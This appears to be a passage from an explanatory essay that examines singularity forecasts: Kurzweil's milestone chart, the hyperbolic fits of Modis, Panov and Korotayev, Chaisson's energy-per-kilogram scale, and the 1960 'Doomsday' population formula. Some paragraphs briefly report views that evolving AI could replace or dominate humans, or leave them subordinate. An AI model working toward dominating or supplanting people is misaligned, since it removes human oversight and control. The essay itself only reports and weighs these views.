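AI does better on the test about information. *Cognition spaces* (2026) argues that for most of history, ideas could persist only in human minds and institutions, and that they can now also persist in language models. Books already stored ideas outside the mind, but a model can also combine ideas and pass the result to another model without a human reader.

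The brain implant is the weakest case because children do not inherit their parents' implants. This is a problem for Kurzweil, who pictures the singularity as a merger of humans and machines. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that a person and a machine can think together increasingly closely without becoming a new unit of selection. Shi describes five levels of integration. At the second, which is already common, AI organizes information while the person still sets the goals and makes the judgments. At the fifth, person and machine would jointly maintain and revise the same record of events, but nobody has shown that this happens. Even if everyone alive reached the fifth level, there would be no major transition in the strict sense unless the pairing was inherited.

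### How a person and a machine could evolve together

Rainey thinks such inheritance would be easy to arrange, and bases this partly on an experiment with bacteria. Rainey and colleagues filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of two strains that differed only in color, red and green, so that a balanced well looked yellow. The strains had no tendency to cooperate. Every 48 hours, the experimenters threw out the 30 wells that were furthest from yellow and started two new wells with samples from each survivor. After 35 rounds, balanced communities persisted. When the experimenters instead chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green strain took over every well. So a rule imposed from outside was enough to make selection act on the pair instead of on each strain separately.

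The human version would need a rule that every child receives an AI system copied from the ones its parents used. Pairs of person and machine would then vary, reproduce and resemble their parents, so selection could act on each pair as a unit. Human genes would not have to change.

Passing on a pairing may be too easy a test for a new kind of individual. A farming family that sows its own seed and hands it down to its children passes on a pairing of family and crop, but few biologists would call that family a new kind of individual. The difference must lie in how faithfully the pairing is passed on and how much each partner comes to depend on the other.

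Time is a bigger difficulty, because 35 rounds took the bacteria ten weeks but 35 human generations take about nine hundred years. Less than one generation remains before 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity. Even if a society adopted Rainey's rule tomorrow, natural selection would have almost no time to shape the pairs by then, and the machines would have changed beyond recognition for other reasons.

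Companies could evolve faster. Rainey imagines a business that stores its routines and accumulated knowledge in an AI system, which someone can then copy into a new business. The new business would resemble the old one, competition would decide which kind spread, and firms would tend to keep the employees who complied with the system.

### A mechanism shared by biology and technology

Erden argues that the singularity would continue evolution, but does not rely on Kurzweil's definition. In both biology and technology, something that works becomes a component of something larger. Organisms reuse old processes to build new structures, and inventors combine existing inventions. Technology also produces knowledge, which produces more technology. Erden therefore expects the same recursive process to lead to the singularity, without any new dynamic. A future AI system would form a better model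 of its surroundings, use it to act more effectively, gather knowledge that had been out of reach, and use that knowledge to improve the model again.

This is a better argument than the appeal to order, because researchers can look for the mechanism in particular cases. But it has the same gap as Kurzweil's argument from indirection, because reuse alone does not make later steps come faster. Bacteria have been reusing old genes for billions of years, and most of their descendants are still single-celled.

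Erden did not think that existing networks could begin such a cycle, because training them on something new overwrites what they learned before. This matters less for a series of models than for a single one, because developers can store the old data and train each successor on old and new data together. Erden considered this impractical for a machine that learns continually, but a laboratory can do it every few months.

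### Energy per kilogram, from stars to laptops

The physicist Chaisson, who ranks the singularity no higher than earlier steps in cosmic evolution, proposes a single measure of complexity for that whole history. In *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (Chaisson, 2014), he divides the energy that flows through a system each second by the system's mass. He reasons that anything organized, whether a star or a city, needs a flow of energy to stay organized. Per kilogram, a human body uses several thousand times as much power as the Sun.

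The table converts his figures into watts per kilogram. For societies, he divides all the energy people use, including fuel, by the mass of their bodies.

| System | Watts per kilogram |
| --- | --- |
| Stars and galaxies | 0.000001 to 0.01 |
| Plants and animals | 0.1 to 10 |
| Australopithecines, 3 million years ago | 2 |
| Hunter-gatherers, 300,000 years ago | 4 |
| Farmers, 10,000 years ago | 10 |
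| Industrial societies, 200 years ago | 30 |
| People in 2014, world average | 50 |
| People in 2014, developed countries | 200 |
| Commercial airliner | 1,000 |
| Military jet | 10,000 |

The energy figure doubled once in the 2.7 million years between the australopithecines and the hunter-gatherers. The doubling time then fell to about 220,000 years between hunter-gatherers and farmers, about 6,000 years between farmers and industrial societies, and about 270 years from then until 2014. This is faster than exponential growth, although the dates and energy figures are rough estimates.

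Chaisson nevertheless finds no sign of a unique event. He compares the singularity with earlier steps such as the origin of life, the first multicellular organisms and the birth of language, each of which went beyond what came before. He also notes that many of his curves flatten into S-curves. The curves for engines and aircraft already seem to be flattening, and perhaps the one for society as a whole.

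Chaisson's figures for computers show the limits of measuring power per kilogram. The ENIAC of the 1940s used 6.4 watts per kilogram, the UNIVAC of the 1950s 9.5, the Cray-1 of the 1970s 32, a desktop of 1990 20, and a MacBook 28. Chaisson says that the rise roughly parallels Moore's law and may even explain it. But the figure fell slightly between the Cray and the MacBook, while the number of transistors on a chip, by his account, rose about a hundred-thousandfold.

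A machine could therefore become vastly more capable without moving on Chaisson's scale, as would happen if a superintelligence ran on the same hardware as the program before it. His data support a long acceleration in energy use, but the absence of a unique event in them is weak evidence against a singularity whose main feature would be intelligence.

### Direction, choice and intelligence

In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess complains that Kurzweil treats the universe like an acorn that is bound to become an oak. Natural selection does not work toward a fixed outcome in this way. *Consciousness at sea* lists the belief that evolution moves toward greater complexity, or toward any other optimum, as a lingering misconception.

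But evolution can trend toward complexity without having a goal. Life began about as simple as living things can be, so lineages that changed at random had far more room to become complex than to become simpler. The maximum complexity of living things would therefore tend to rise over time, even if most life stayed bacterial. This is a reasonable answer, though it doesn't let us predict how fast this will happen or which lineage will become most complex. Defenders of Kurzweil can add that technology has a direction because engineers have goals. That is true, but it weakens their claim that technology continues biological evolution, because natural selection has no foresight.

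Bess also stresses that people can decide not to build a machine, whereas no species decides whether to accept a mutation. People can also destroy themselves first, as they nearly did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He concludes that humanity probably has no fixed destiny. The usual reply is that competition takes the choice away, because a company or country that refuses a useful technology falls behind one that accepts it. Rainey's copied businesses would work like this. Competition is a good reason to expect refusal to be difficult, but not impossible, since a law or treaty can bind all the competitors at once.

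Chaisson argues that because his curves rise naturally, people should not halt the growth of machines. That does not follow, because natural things can be bad. Elsewhere in the same paper, he also treats the curves as open to human choice. He calculates that if the use of non-renewable energy keeps growing by 2 percent a year, its waste heat alone will warm the Earth by 3°C in about 280 years, and he urges people to switch to solar power.

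The most damaging of the three objections is that more order or energy does not have to mean more intelligence, and Chaisson himself supplies the evidence for it. His scale ranks a military jet hundreds of times higher than a human brain, and he warns that it measures complexity, not necessarily intelligence. Kurzweil can reply that he never equated the two, and that brain size and computing capacity have risen in the lines that led to humans and to modern computers. But then his claim is only about those two lines, and it should be tested by measuring what machines can do, because thirteen billion years of cosmic history add very little evidence for it.

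### Merger or succession

Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines. He thinks neural implants have already begun to put machine intelligence in the brain, and that the machine part will at least double in power every year while the biological part stays the same. If the machine part starts with one percent of the biological part's power and doubles every year, it will match the biological part in less than seven years and be about 10,000 times as powerful after twenty. Kurzweil accepts that the nonbiological part will predominate, but he still regards the result as human because he thinks reaching beyond our limits is what defines our species.

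The roboticist Hans Moravec instead expected robots to succeed humans. His 1999 book *Robot*, as quoted by Kurzweil, describes the robots of the 2040s as our "evolutionary heirs" and as "children of our minds" that will learn our skills and share our values. Moravec had already used the image in the title of *Mind Children* (1988). These robots would inherit our culture but not our genes, so they would not be descendants in the biological sense. Whether they would inherit our values along with our skills is an open question.

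Major evolutionary transitions do not usually replace older forms of life with new ones. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* stresses that simpler forms of life continue to live alongside more complex ones, and Chaisson hopes that people and machines will coexist in a similar way. Szathmáry has nonetheless warned, in a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, of a new major transition in which evolving AI will "replace or at least dominate humans".

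A merger could also go badly for humans. When two microbes formed the first complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion. Rainey argues that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees control to the side that started the partnership, so humans could end up essential but subordinate, like the mitochondrion.

A merger would transform people who were alive before it, while in a succession they would only watch, and their successors would be machines that had never been human. A forecast of one can therefore fail while a forecast of the other comes true. If machines far more intelligent than humans arrived in 2045 and nobody had connected a brain to them, Moravec's forecast would have been much more accurate than Kurzweil's.

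## The chart of ever shorter gaps between milestones

Kurzweil's main evidence that biology and technology form one accelerating process is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". Each point is a milestone, an event counted as a major step in the history of life or technology. The horizontal axis shows how long ago the milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. By Kurzweil's count, about two billion years passed between the origin of life and the first complex cells, but only fourteen between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

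Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten, and billions of years fit on the same page as decades. The points lie close to a straight line. If the line reflects history, evolution and technology have been speeding up according to a single rule for four billion years. But people chose the milestones, so the line might instead result from how people choose them.

### How Kurzweil and Modis chose the milestones

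Kurzweil first drew the chart from his own list. The obvious objection was that he had picked events to fit, so he wrote that the line "does not depend on my particular selection of events" and redrew the chart from fifteen lists, including ones from the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points formed a thicker band because the lists disagreed about dates, but they followed the same line.

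Modis, the critic who expects every exponential to level off, had collected these lists for his own research. He looked for clusters in the dates of their 302 events and reduced them to 28 "canonical milestones", each dated to the average of its cluster. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, for example, struck 66 million years ago but appears at about 55 million because it shares a cluster with the first primates. Kurzweil's third version of the chart uses these clusters.

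Modis acknowledges weaknesses in his data. Only twelve of the fifteen lists were independent. One consisted of his own guesses. Another, from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, had no dates, so Modis added them. A biology professor had written one of the lists as an assignment for a class. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period with dates, and the specialists who wrote most of the others concentrated on their own fields.

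### A hyperbola that ends in 2029

Kurzweil never fitted a formula to the milestones. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, did so by converting each gap into a rate, so that a gap of 50 years became one-fiftieth of a milestone per year. He then looked for the curve that came closest to 27 of Modis's milestones, and found

$$\text{milestones per year} = \frac{2.054}{2029 - \text{year}}$$

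This is hyperbolic growth, and it reaches infinity in 2029. The fit has an R² of 0.999. (R² measures how much of the variation in the data a curve accounts for, and 1 is perfect.)

Each gap is about half the time remaining until 2029. In 1829, with 200 years left, milestones came about once a century. In the year 29, with 2,000 years left, they came about once every thousand years, and two billion years ago they came about once every billion years.

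Kurzweil calls this acceleration exponential, but that doesn't match his own chart. Korotayev's formula gives a gap of 14 years in 2000. If the rate had doubled every decade of the twentieth century, as Kurzweil claims, the gap in 1900 would have been more than 14,000 years, but on Modis's list it was 50 years. Korotayev finds it strange that Kurzweil printed a graph of 1/x a few pages after the milestone chart and didn't notice that they were the same curve.

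The R² of 0.999 makes the fit look better than it is. The typical gap on Modis's list differs from the formula's prediction by about a fifth, and the gap after the first stone tools is 50 percent longer than predicted. These errors hardly affect R² because the gaps range from 45 years to six billion, and a 50 percent error is tiny on that scale. *A Cute Gimmick*, a 2006 post from the Technology Liberation Front, makes the same complaint about the chart itself, where doubling or halving any number barely moves the point.

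The date is also imprecise, despite the four billion years of data. It depends almost entirely on the last few milestones, because moving the singularity from 2029 to 2059 changes the time remaining at the invention of agriculture by only about 0.3 percent, and at older milestones by even less. Modis lists no milestones between 1950 (DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy) and 1995 (the internet). Adding the personal computer in the mid-1970s, which Kurzweil's own list includes, moves the best-fitting date from 2029 to about 2010.

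### Which milestones have arrived since 2000

The formula can be checked against the years since Modis's list ended. Adding up the rate from the start of 2000 gives 4.7 milestones by January 2026, when the rate should have been about two every three years. By early December 2026, the total should be 5.4 and the rate about one a year.

This overcounts slightly, because Korotayev fitted the formula to whole gaps and the rate rises within each gap. If we instead calculate one gap at a time, starting with the internet in 1995, the formula puts new milestones in mid-2011, early 2020, mid-2024 and August 2026. The next would come in October 2027, and infinitely many more would have to follow before 2029. So the formula implies four or five milestones so far this century, depending on the counting method.

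Smartphones, gene editing with CRISPR, mRNA vaccines and chatbots built on large language models could fill the four places, although their dates don't match very well. One could as easily argue that there has been only one milestone, or none. Modis's entry for 1950 combines the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik. By that standard, everything since 2000 could be a single milestone, and the acceleration would have stopped. But "techniques for starting fire" has its own entry, separate from the domestication of fire 300,000 years earlier, and by that standard a dozen inventions since 2000 might qualify.

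Modis defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next milestone, so nobody can know the importance of the latest one until another arrives. He also had no separate measure of change. He assumed all the milestones were equally important and calculated the change from the gaps, so his graph of rising change contains the same information as the chart of shrinking gaps.

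Modis then extended this graph with an exponential curve and an S-curve. The exponential, in which each milestone brings about twice as much change as the last, predicted milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. By 2022 they would have been arriving every six days, with infinite change less than a year later. The S-curve fitted slightly better and put the next milestones in 2033 and 2078, with ever longer gaps after that. Modis called the better fit a weak argument for the S-curve. He preferred it because in 2012 he could see no obvious candidate for the milestone that the exponential had predicted for 2009.

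The infinite change due by 2023 didn't happen, so the exponential version has failed. But Modis was too quick to conclude that a milestone was missing. In 2012 researchers showed that CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place, and a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a margin that turned the field toward deep learning. Few people would have named either as a world-shaking event that year. Modis thought the importance of such events becomes clear at once, as it had with the internet and nuclear energy, but newspapers gave the transistor only a few paragraphs at first.

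Growth along the S-curve peaks in the mid-1990s. Because the curve is symmetrical, Modis concluded that the universe has roughly another 15 billion years to go, which is a large claim to base on a list of milestones that ends with the internet.

### A second list from Moscow

The physicist Alexander Panov compiled his own list in Moscow while Modis was working in Geneva, and neither knew about the other. Korotayev compared their references and found no source in common. Modis had used only Western works in English. Of Panov's thirty sources, eighteen were Russian works and nine were Russian translations.

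Panov's *Scaling law of the biological evolution* (2005) lists nineteen "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the information revolution of 1950. Panov fitted a series in which each phase is shorter than the last by a constant factor. The best fit gave a factor of 2.67, with the phases shrinking to nothing in 2004, give or take 15 years. Korotayev fitted a hyperbola to the same list and got a singularity date of 2027, again with an R² of 0.999.

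| Who made the fit | Whose milestones | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Panov | Panov | singularity in 2004 ± 15 years |
| Korotayev | Panov | singularity in 2027 |
| Korotayev | Modis | singularity in 2029 |
| Modis, exponential fit | Modis | infinite change by 2023 |
| Modis, S-curve fit | Modis | fastest change in the mid-1990s |

Korotayev was impressed that two such different lists gave dates only two years apart. He had doubted both lists and had many complaints about their events and dates, but the matching curves changed his mind. The match looks less impressive in the table, where Panov's list gives 2004 by one method and 2027 by another, and 2027 is outside Panov's own margin of error.

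Panov acknowledges that there is "no exact method" for choosing the revolutions, and writes that every date could move by up to 30 percent without harm. His list was independent of Modis, but not of the idea it supports, that history is accelerating. For human history he followed the periods proposed by two earlier Russian scholars, Igor Diakonov and Sergei Kapitza, who had both already argued for that idea. Diakonov had written in 1994 of a coming "singularity of history".

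Panov also extended his line backward, where it doesn't fit either. It implies that the chemical evolution that led to life should have taken about six billion years, but by the estimate he cites, it took less than 0.2 billion on Earth. To keep the line, he suggested that the chemistry happened on older planets elsewhere in the galaxy and that life then travelled here. This is possible, but the more natural conclusion is that the rule doesn't hold before life began.

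Neither Panov nor Korotayev expects progress to become infinite. Korotayev thinks the date marks the point where acceleration gives way to a long slowdown. This has already happened to world population, which once followed a similar curve toward a similar date. In HSE University's interview *Andrey Korotayev in Tanzania*, he says that a singularity occurred in 2018. He expects a new wave of acceleration from 2030 and another singularity in 2106, give or take 20 to 30 years. If he is right, the curve is evidence against Kurzweil's forecast, even if the milestones are sound.

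### Whether the line may be extended

Kurzweil's chart stops about thirty years before he published it. In September 2005 the blogger Kevin Drum, who agreed with Kurzweil that intelligent machines were coming, extended the line to the previous month in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*. The extended line implied that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart, and Drum asked why the singularity was still forty years off.

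Kurzweil replied by email that it isn't valid to extend a line on a chart with two logarithmic axes. He said the chart was only meant to show that change had accelerated in the past. A forecast needs ordinary calendar time on the horizontal axis, he wrote, and even then the forecaster has to show that the trend won't run into a limit. The next year, in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) called Drum's extension "utterly invalid".

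He is right about the axis. It marks years before the present in powers of ten, so ten years ago is followed by one year ago, then a tenth of a year. The present is infinitely far along the axis, so the future cannot appear on it.

The chart still isn't good evidence for Kurzweil's forecast. When Korotayev plotted the same milestones against calendar time, as Kurzweil requires, they formed a curve that goes to infinity in 2029. Kurzweil accepts only trends that form a straight line on a logarithmic scale against calendar time. By his own rule, the milestones can't be used to forecast anything, so "Countdown to Singularity" is a poor title for the chart. He recommends a different chart, which shows how quickly people took up the telephone, television and mobile phones. That chart may be valid to extend, but it covers little more than a century and doesn't include milestones such as the origin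 of life.

### How to get the same line from a village

The more serious objection is that the line would appear even if nothing had accelerated. A village might have kept a chronicle for ten thousand years, with exactly one notable event in every year. Someone choosing ten of those events for an anniversary booklet would want to cover the whole history but also interest people living now, so they would pick a few from the last century, a few from the last thousand years, and a few from earlier.

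| Years ago | Event | Years to the next event in the booklet | Gap as a share of the time before now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | first hut | 5,000 | 50% |
| 5,000 | great flood | 3,000 | 60% |
| 2,000 | first well | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1,000 | fire | 500 | 50% |
| 500 | stone bridge | 300 | 60% |
| 200 | mill | 100 | 50% |
| 100 | school | 50 | 50% |
| 50 | paved road | 30 | 60% |
| 20 | new school roof | 10 | 50% |
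| 10 | bus stop | – | – |

These events form a nearly perfect straight line on Kurzweil's axes, and each gap is about half the time left before the present. The chronicle has one event a year from beginning to end, but the plotted events make the villagers seem to be accelerating toward a singularity.

*Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) gives the general proof. Suppose that a list maker spreads events evenly over the powers of ten. If one event happened t years ago, the next happened rt years ago, where r is the same fraction each time. The gap between them is

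$$t - rt = (1 - r)\,t$$

so the gap is always the same share of the time before the present. On two logarithmic axes, that is a straight line. With three events for each power of ten, r is 0.46 and each gap is 54 percent of the time before the present.

The figure of "half the time remaining" depends mostly on how many events the compiler wanted. Modis has about three milestones for each power of ten, which makes each gap about half the time remaining. Panov has a little over two, so his gaps are about five-eighths of it. Modis also used logarithmic intervals when he looked for clusters, which may have made his milestones more evenly spaced than the original lists. But even events scattered at random over the powers of ten would typically give an R² of around 0.97.

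The explanation also accounts for the date. A list that followed the recipe exactly would put the singularity on the day its author finished the list. Panov's fit gave 2004, and his paper appeared in 2005. Modis measured time back from 2000 but left out a milestone around 1975 that the recipe required, which is why Korotayev's date falls a few decades later.

### A singularity near at any date

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, pointed out in his Technium essay *The Singularity Is Always Near* that someone could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and found a singularity about to happen then. Kelly concluded that the singularity is a mirage that moves with the observer.

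This is true only if Franklin makes his own list. With Modis's milestones, the latest gap he could measure would be the 314 years between the Renaissance and the industrial revolution. Since a gap should be half the time remaining, he would expect the singularity in about 2100, three centuries ahead. Observers at different times should agree on the one special date of a true hyperbola. But Franklin would not have used a list that skips from the printing press to the steam engine. He would have added the telescope, calculus, the lightning rod and probably the hot-air balloon, which would have moved his singularity much closer to 1800.

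*A Cute Gimmick* tries this with a list written as if in 1906. The list puts the printing press 450 years ago, the steam engine 200, the railroad 100, the telegraph 70, the telephone 30 and radio 12. On average, the gap between one milestone and the next is half the time from the earlier one to 1906, the same rule Korotayev found in Modis's data. The post suggests that the atomic bomb may have been the twentieth century's singularity. It also asks why Kurzweil combines the telephone, electricity and radio into one milestone, when three separate ones about fifteen years apart would not have fit his line.

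Kurzweil answered Kelly that smooth growth can still have sudden effects. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000 in a few years, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million to 80 million, and although the curve looked the same, this growth changed the world. The argument is a good defence of forecasts about computing, because the amount of computing matters in itself and can be compared with a brain. It does little to support the milestone chart, because nobody has an independent count of milestones.

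When Kelly republished the essay in early 2026, a reader objected that his argument is only about rates, whereas the rules of a society can change abruptly even while every curve stays smooth. Kelly agreed that he had conflated the two ideas, and said that such a change could come "any day now". Kelly's argument therefore removes a reason to expect a singularity at a particular date, but doesn't show that one is unlikely.

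### Why agreement between lists is weak evidence

The best reply to these objections is that many people made these lists for different purposes, most of them without trying to prove acceleration, and still got the same line. Panov and Modis used different books in different languages, which makes a shared mistake less likely.

But the lists agree more on the spacing of milestones than on the milestones themselves. Korotayev found only one milestone, the origin of life, to which Modis and Panov give much the same name and date. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and they are mostly different. Modis includes the first flowering plants and the first orangutan, while Panov has the spread of the reptiles and symmetrical stone tools. Korotayev takes this as proof that the lists are independent, which it is. But if history had a series of great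 turning points, two careful people should have found roughly the same ones. Agreement on the spacing but not the events is what one would expect if the spacing came from the people making the lists.

Panov and Modis could have picked up the same habit without using the same book. Both were physicists looking back from about the year 2000, and physicists routinely use logarithmic scales. People also know and care more about recent events. Less evidence survives from the distant past, and an invention that amazed everyone 300,000 years ago has probably left no trace. Modis himself raises the possibility of a bias toward recent events in an afterthought to the paper. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either.

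Some of the acceleration is surely real. Microbes were the only life for a very long time, and stone tools improved more slowly than computers. Population growth may explain part of it. *Special Present fallacy* followed an earlier post in which the same writer argued that the last two thousand years fit a constant rate of two breakthroughs per century for every billion people. But the milestone chart would look much the same whether or not history had accelerated, so it can't be used to determine which happened. Measures that don't depend on someone's sense of importance, such as energy use or the price of computing, are far better evidence.

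### Another asteroid

Even if the milestones were beyond dispute, they might not follow a law. In *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, proposed a test for forecasts that extend a trend without explaining its cause. The test is to imagine plausible changes to the past and see how they would affect the forecast. If a small accident could have changed the trend without affecting the outcome, or the outcome without affecting the trend, the forecast is unreliable.

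Kurzweil's trend could easily have been disrupted. Another asteroid, a different climate or continents in other places could have sped up evolution or delayed it by millions of years. The eruption of the Toba volcano about 74,000 years ago might have killed every human. The objection that any forecast assumes there will be no catastrophes is weak here, because the trend already runs through several mass extinctions and a few more ought not to break it. Armstrong finds Moore's law much harder to break. If Intel had gone bankrupt early, or nobody had thought of a particular chip design, other companies and designs would probably have taken over.

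One of his readers objected that people are bad at imagining alternative pasts because they don't know what an invention depended on. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887, which failed to find the "ether" thought to carry light, might seem to have been possible a century earlier, but it needed screws more precise than anyone could have made then. A smooth trend can reflect such hidden requirements better than a story about a clever inventor.

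Another reader noted that after a couple of million years of hunting and gathering, people began farming independently in at least seven places within a few thousand years. That suggests that some milestones don't depend on luck. The usual explanation is that the last ice age had just ended. If so, farming was likely once the climate allowed it, but a longer ice age would have delayed it and everything that followed.

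Suppose the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs had struck ten million years later, and mammals, humans and computers had all followed ten million years late. The delay would be only about 15 percent of the time since the asteroid, less than the typical error in Korotayev's fit. People in that world would count back from their own present, choose about three milestones for each power of ten, and draw the same straight line. The singularity they predicted would also be a few decades away, ten million years after 2029.

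## The population forecast that pointed to November 2026

The one well-known singularity forecast whose date has passed was based on population, which, unlike a list of milestones, can simply be counted. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbola to about two thousand years of world population data. The curve reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. On that day, the world had about 8.3 billion people and its population was growing by less than one percent a year.

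### The formula and the assumption behind it

The three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They gathered 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and checked that these did not simply copy one another. With N for the number of people and t for the year, the best fit was

$$N = \frac{1.79\times10^{11}}{(2026.87-t)^{0.990}}$$

The margin of error is plus or minus 5.5 years for the date, 8 percent for the constant in the numerator, and 0.009 for the exponent. The population estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent.

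Since the exponent is nearly 1, the forecast population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, and each doubling takes about half the time that remains. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives doubling times of about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle, and this leads to an S-curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues accepted that for creatures that can only compete. But people communicate, so they can form coalitions. In the extreme case all of humanity acts as a single player in a game against nature, and every extra person makes that player stronger. They therefore assumed that the growth rate rises with the population:

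$$\frac{1}{N}\frac{dN}{dt} = a_0N^{1/k}$$

a₀ is a constant, and k is the exponent in the first formula. When k is close to 1, a population twice as large grows at about twice the percentage rate. This is the hyperbolic case of the general growth rule, with φ at about 2. The fit supports the shape of the curve, but it is weak evidence that coalitions caused the growth, since any other reason for larger populations to grow faster would give the same curve.

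The hyperbola can also be used to answer Kelly's complaint that the singularity is near at any date. By the paper's calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted the 2026 date to within 300 years using evidence from his own time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

### How seriously the authors meant it

November 13 was von Foerster's birthday. "It was a joke," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The fitted date, 2026.87, does fall in mid-November, but its margin of 5.5 years in either direction is too wide to single out a day. In 1960, Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* explained that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population and used the equation to get attention for birth control.

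Pessimists expected famine, while optimists expected technology to feed any number of people. Von Foerster and his colleagues agreed with the optimists, because people had always found the technology they needed, but concluded that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". A day before it reaches infinity, the formula gives about 62 trillion people, with 2.2 square metres of land each. To prevent this, they proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to keep births equal to deaths. In 1960 that meant halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family.

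The forecast was that population would approach infinity if it kept growing as before. The authors hoped it would not, but they took the trend seriously and wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years.

### When population left the curve

The table compares the formula with the actual population. The population figures up to 1990 come from Kremer (1993), *Population Growth and Technological Change*, and the 2023 figure comes from Yakovenko (2025), *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. The last figure adds about 70 million people for each year after 2023.

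| Date | Formula | Actual population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year 1 | 95 million | 170 million |
| 1500 | 360 million | 425 million |
| 1700 | 580 million | 610 million |
| 1900 | 1.5 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion |
| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2023 | 54 billion | 8.1 billion |
| 13 October 2026 | 2 trillion | 8.3 billion |

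The forecast is wrong even allowing for its margin of error. If the date of infinite population is moved to 2032, the late end of the margin, the formula still gives more than 30 billion people for November 2026.

For three decades after 1960, the formula's population figures were, if anything, too low. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter only around 1993, about when the curve overtook the real population. But the real growth rate had stopped following the formula much earlier. It peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and averaged about 1.9 percent in the 1970s, while the formula's rate kept climbing, to 2.1 percent in 1980 and 2.7 percent in 1990. The real population was about 12 percent above the curve in 1970, so the curve took two more decades to catch up. Anyone who checked only the totals would have thought the forecast was succeeding for some 25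 years after growth stopped accelerating.

### Why more people meant faster growth, and then didn't

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism by which a larger population speeds up technological progress, whereas von Foerster and his colleagues had offered a metaphor about coalitions. Inventing something costs the same however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. Technology therefore improves at a rate gp, where p is the population and g is the research output of one person.

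For most of history, better technology did not make people richer for long. They raised more children until land became scarce and income fell back to its old level. If land accounts for a share s of output, this gives

$$\frac{p'}{p} = \frac{g}{s}\,p$$

When s is one third, technology that is 1 percent better eventually supports about 3 percent more people. The growth rate is again proportional to the population, so the population follows a hyperbola here too.

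Kremer tested the equation on 37 periods since one million BC and found that each extra billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more annual population growth. Von Foerster's constant implies about 0.56. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another and found that those that started with more people made faster technological progress. This comparison is better evidence for the mechanism than the curve, because many explanations would fit a single rising series.

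The same model explains the slowdown. Technology improves ever faster as the population grows, but people can multiply only so fast. Eventually technology improves faster than the population grows, and income keeps rising. At low incomes, extra money means more surviving children. At higher incomes the effect reverses, because time spent on children costs more in lost wages, especially as women's earnings rise, and because parents choose to have fewer children and give each more schooling. Population growth then falls while income continues to rise, which ends the loop.

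Fertility did fall. Shendruk puts the world's birth rate at roughly half its 1960 level, which is about the cut that von Foerster and his colleagues had asked for. Cohen says that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is a little unfair, since he wanted people to have fewer. But he assumed that this would take an extraordinarily difficult effort of control, and most of the decline happened without a peoplo-stat. China's one-child policy is the obvious exception.

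In 1960, the world population total showed no sign that the formula would fail, but there was evidence in the figures for rich countries, where birth rates in western Europe and North America had fallen for decades before the postwar baby boom. More simply, the formula was bound to fail because it required impossible growth. From about 2002 it required more than 4 percent a year, which few countries have ever sustained from births alone, and as November 2026 approached it required the population to double in less time than a pregnancy takes.

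### A refit that reaches infinity in 2030

The physicist Victor Yakovenko repeated the exercise with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted one divided by the population, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that falls to zero on the date when the population would become infinite. The data form a straight line only from about 1700 to 2000. Extended, that line reaches zero in 2030, close to the date of 2029 that Korotayev got from Modis's milestones.

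Until about 3000 BCE the population grew exponentially, multiplying by 2.7 about every 2,800 years. Growth then sped up gradually until around 1700, when the pace suddenly quadrupled. Yakovenko attributes this jump to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels. Von Foerster fitted a single law to two thousand years of growth that followed at least two, which is probably why his formula is so far off for the year 1.

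After 2000 the points bend away from the line. Yakovenko replaces the hyperbola with a curve that follows it at first but later peaks, which he predicts will happen in 2030 at 8.23 billion people. A hyperbola's growth time, the population divided by its yearly increase, shrinks by one year every year, and he argues that the pattern should break once that time approaches a human lifespan. This is a sensible reason to expect a slowdown but a weak one to expect a peak in 2030. At recent rates of growth, the world passed 8.23 billion around the end of 2025, and the United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s.

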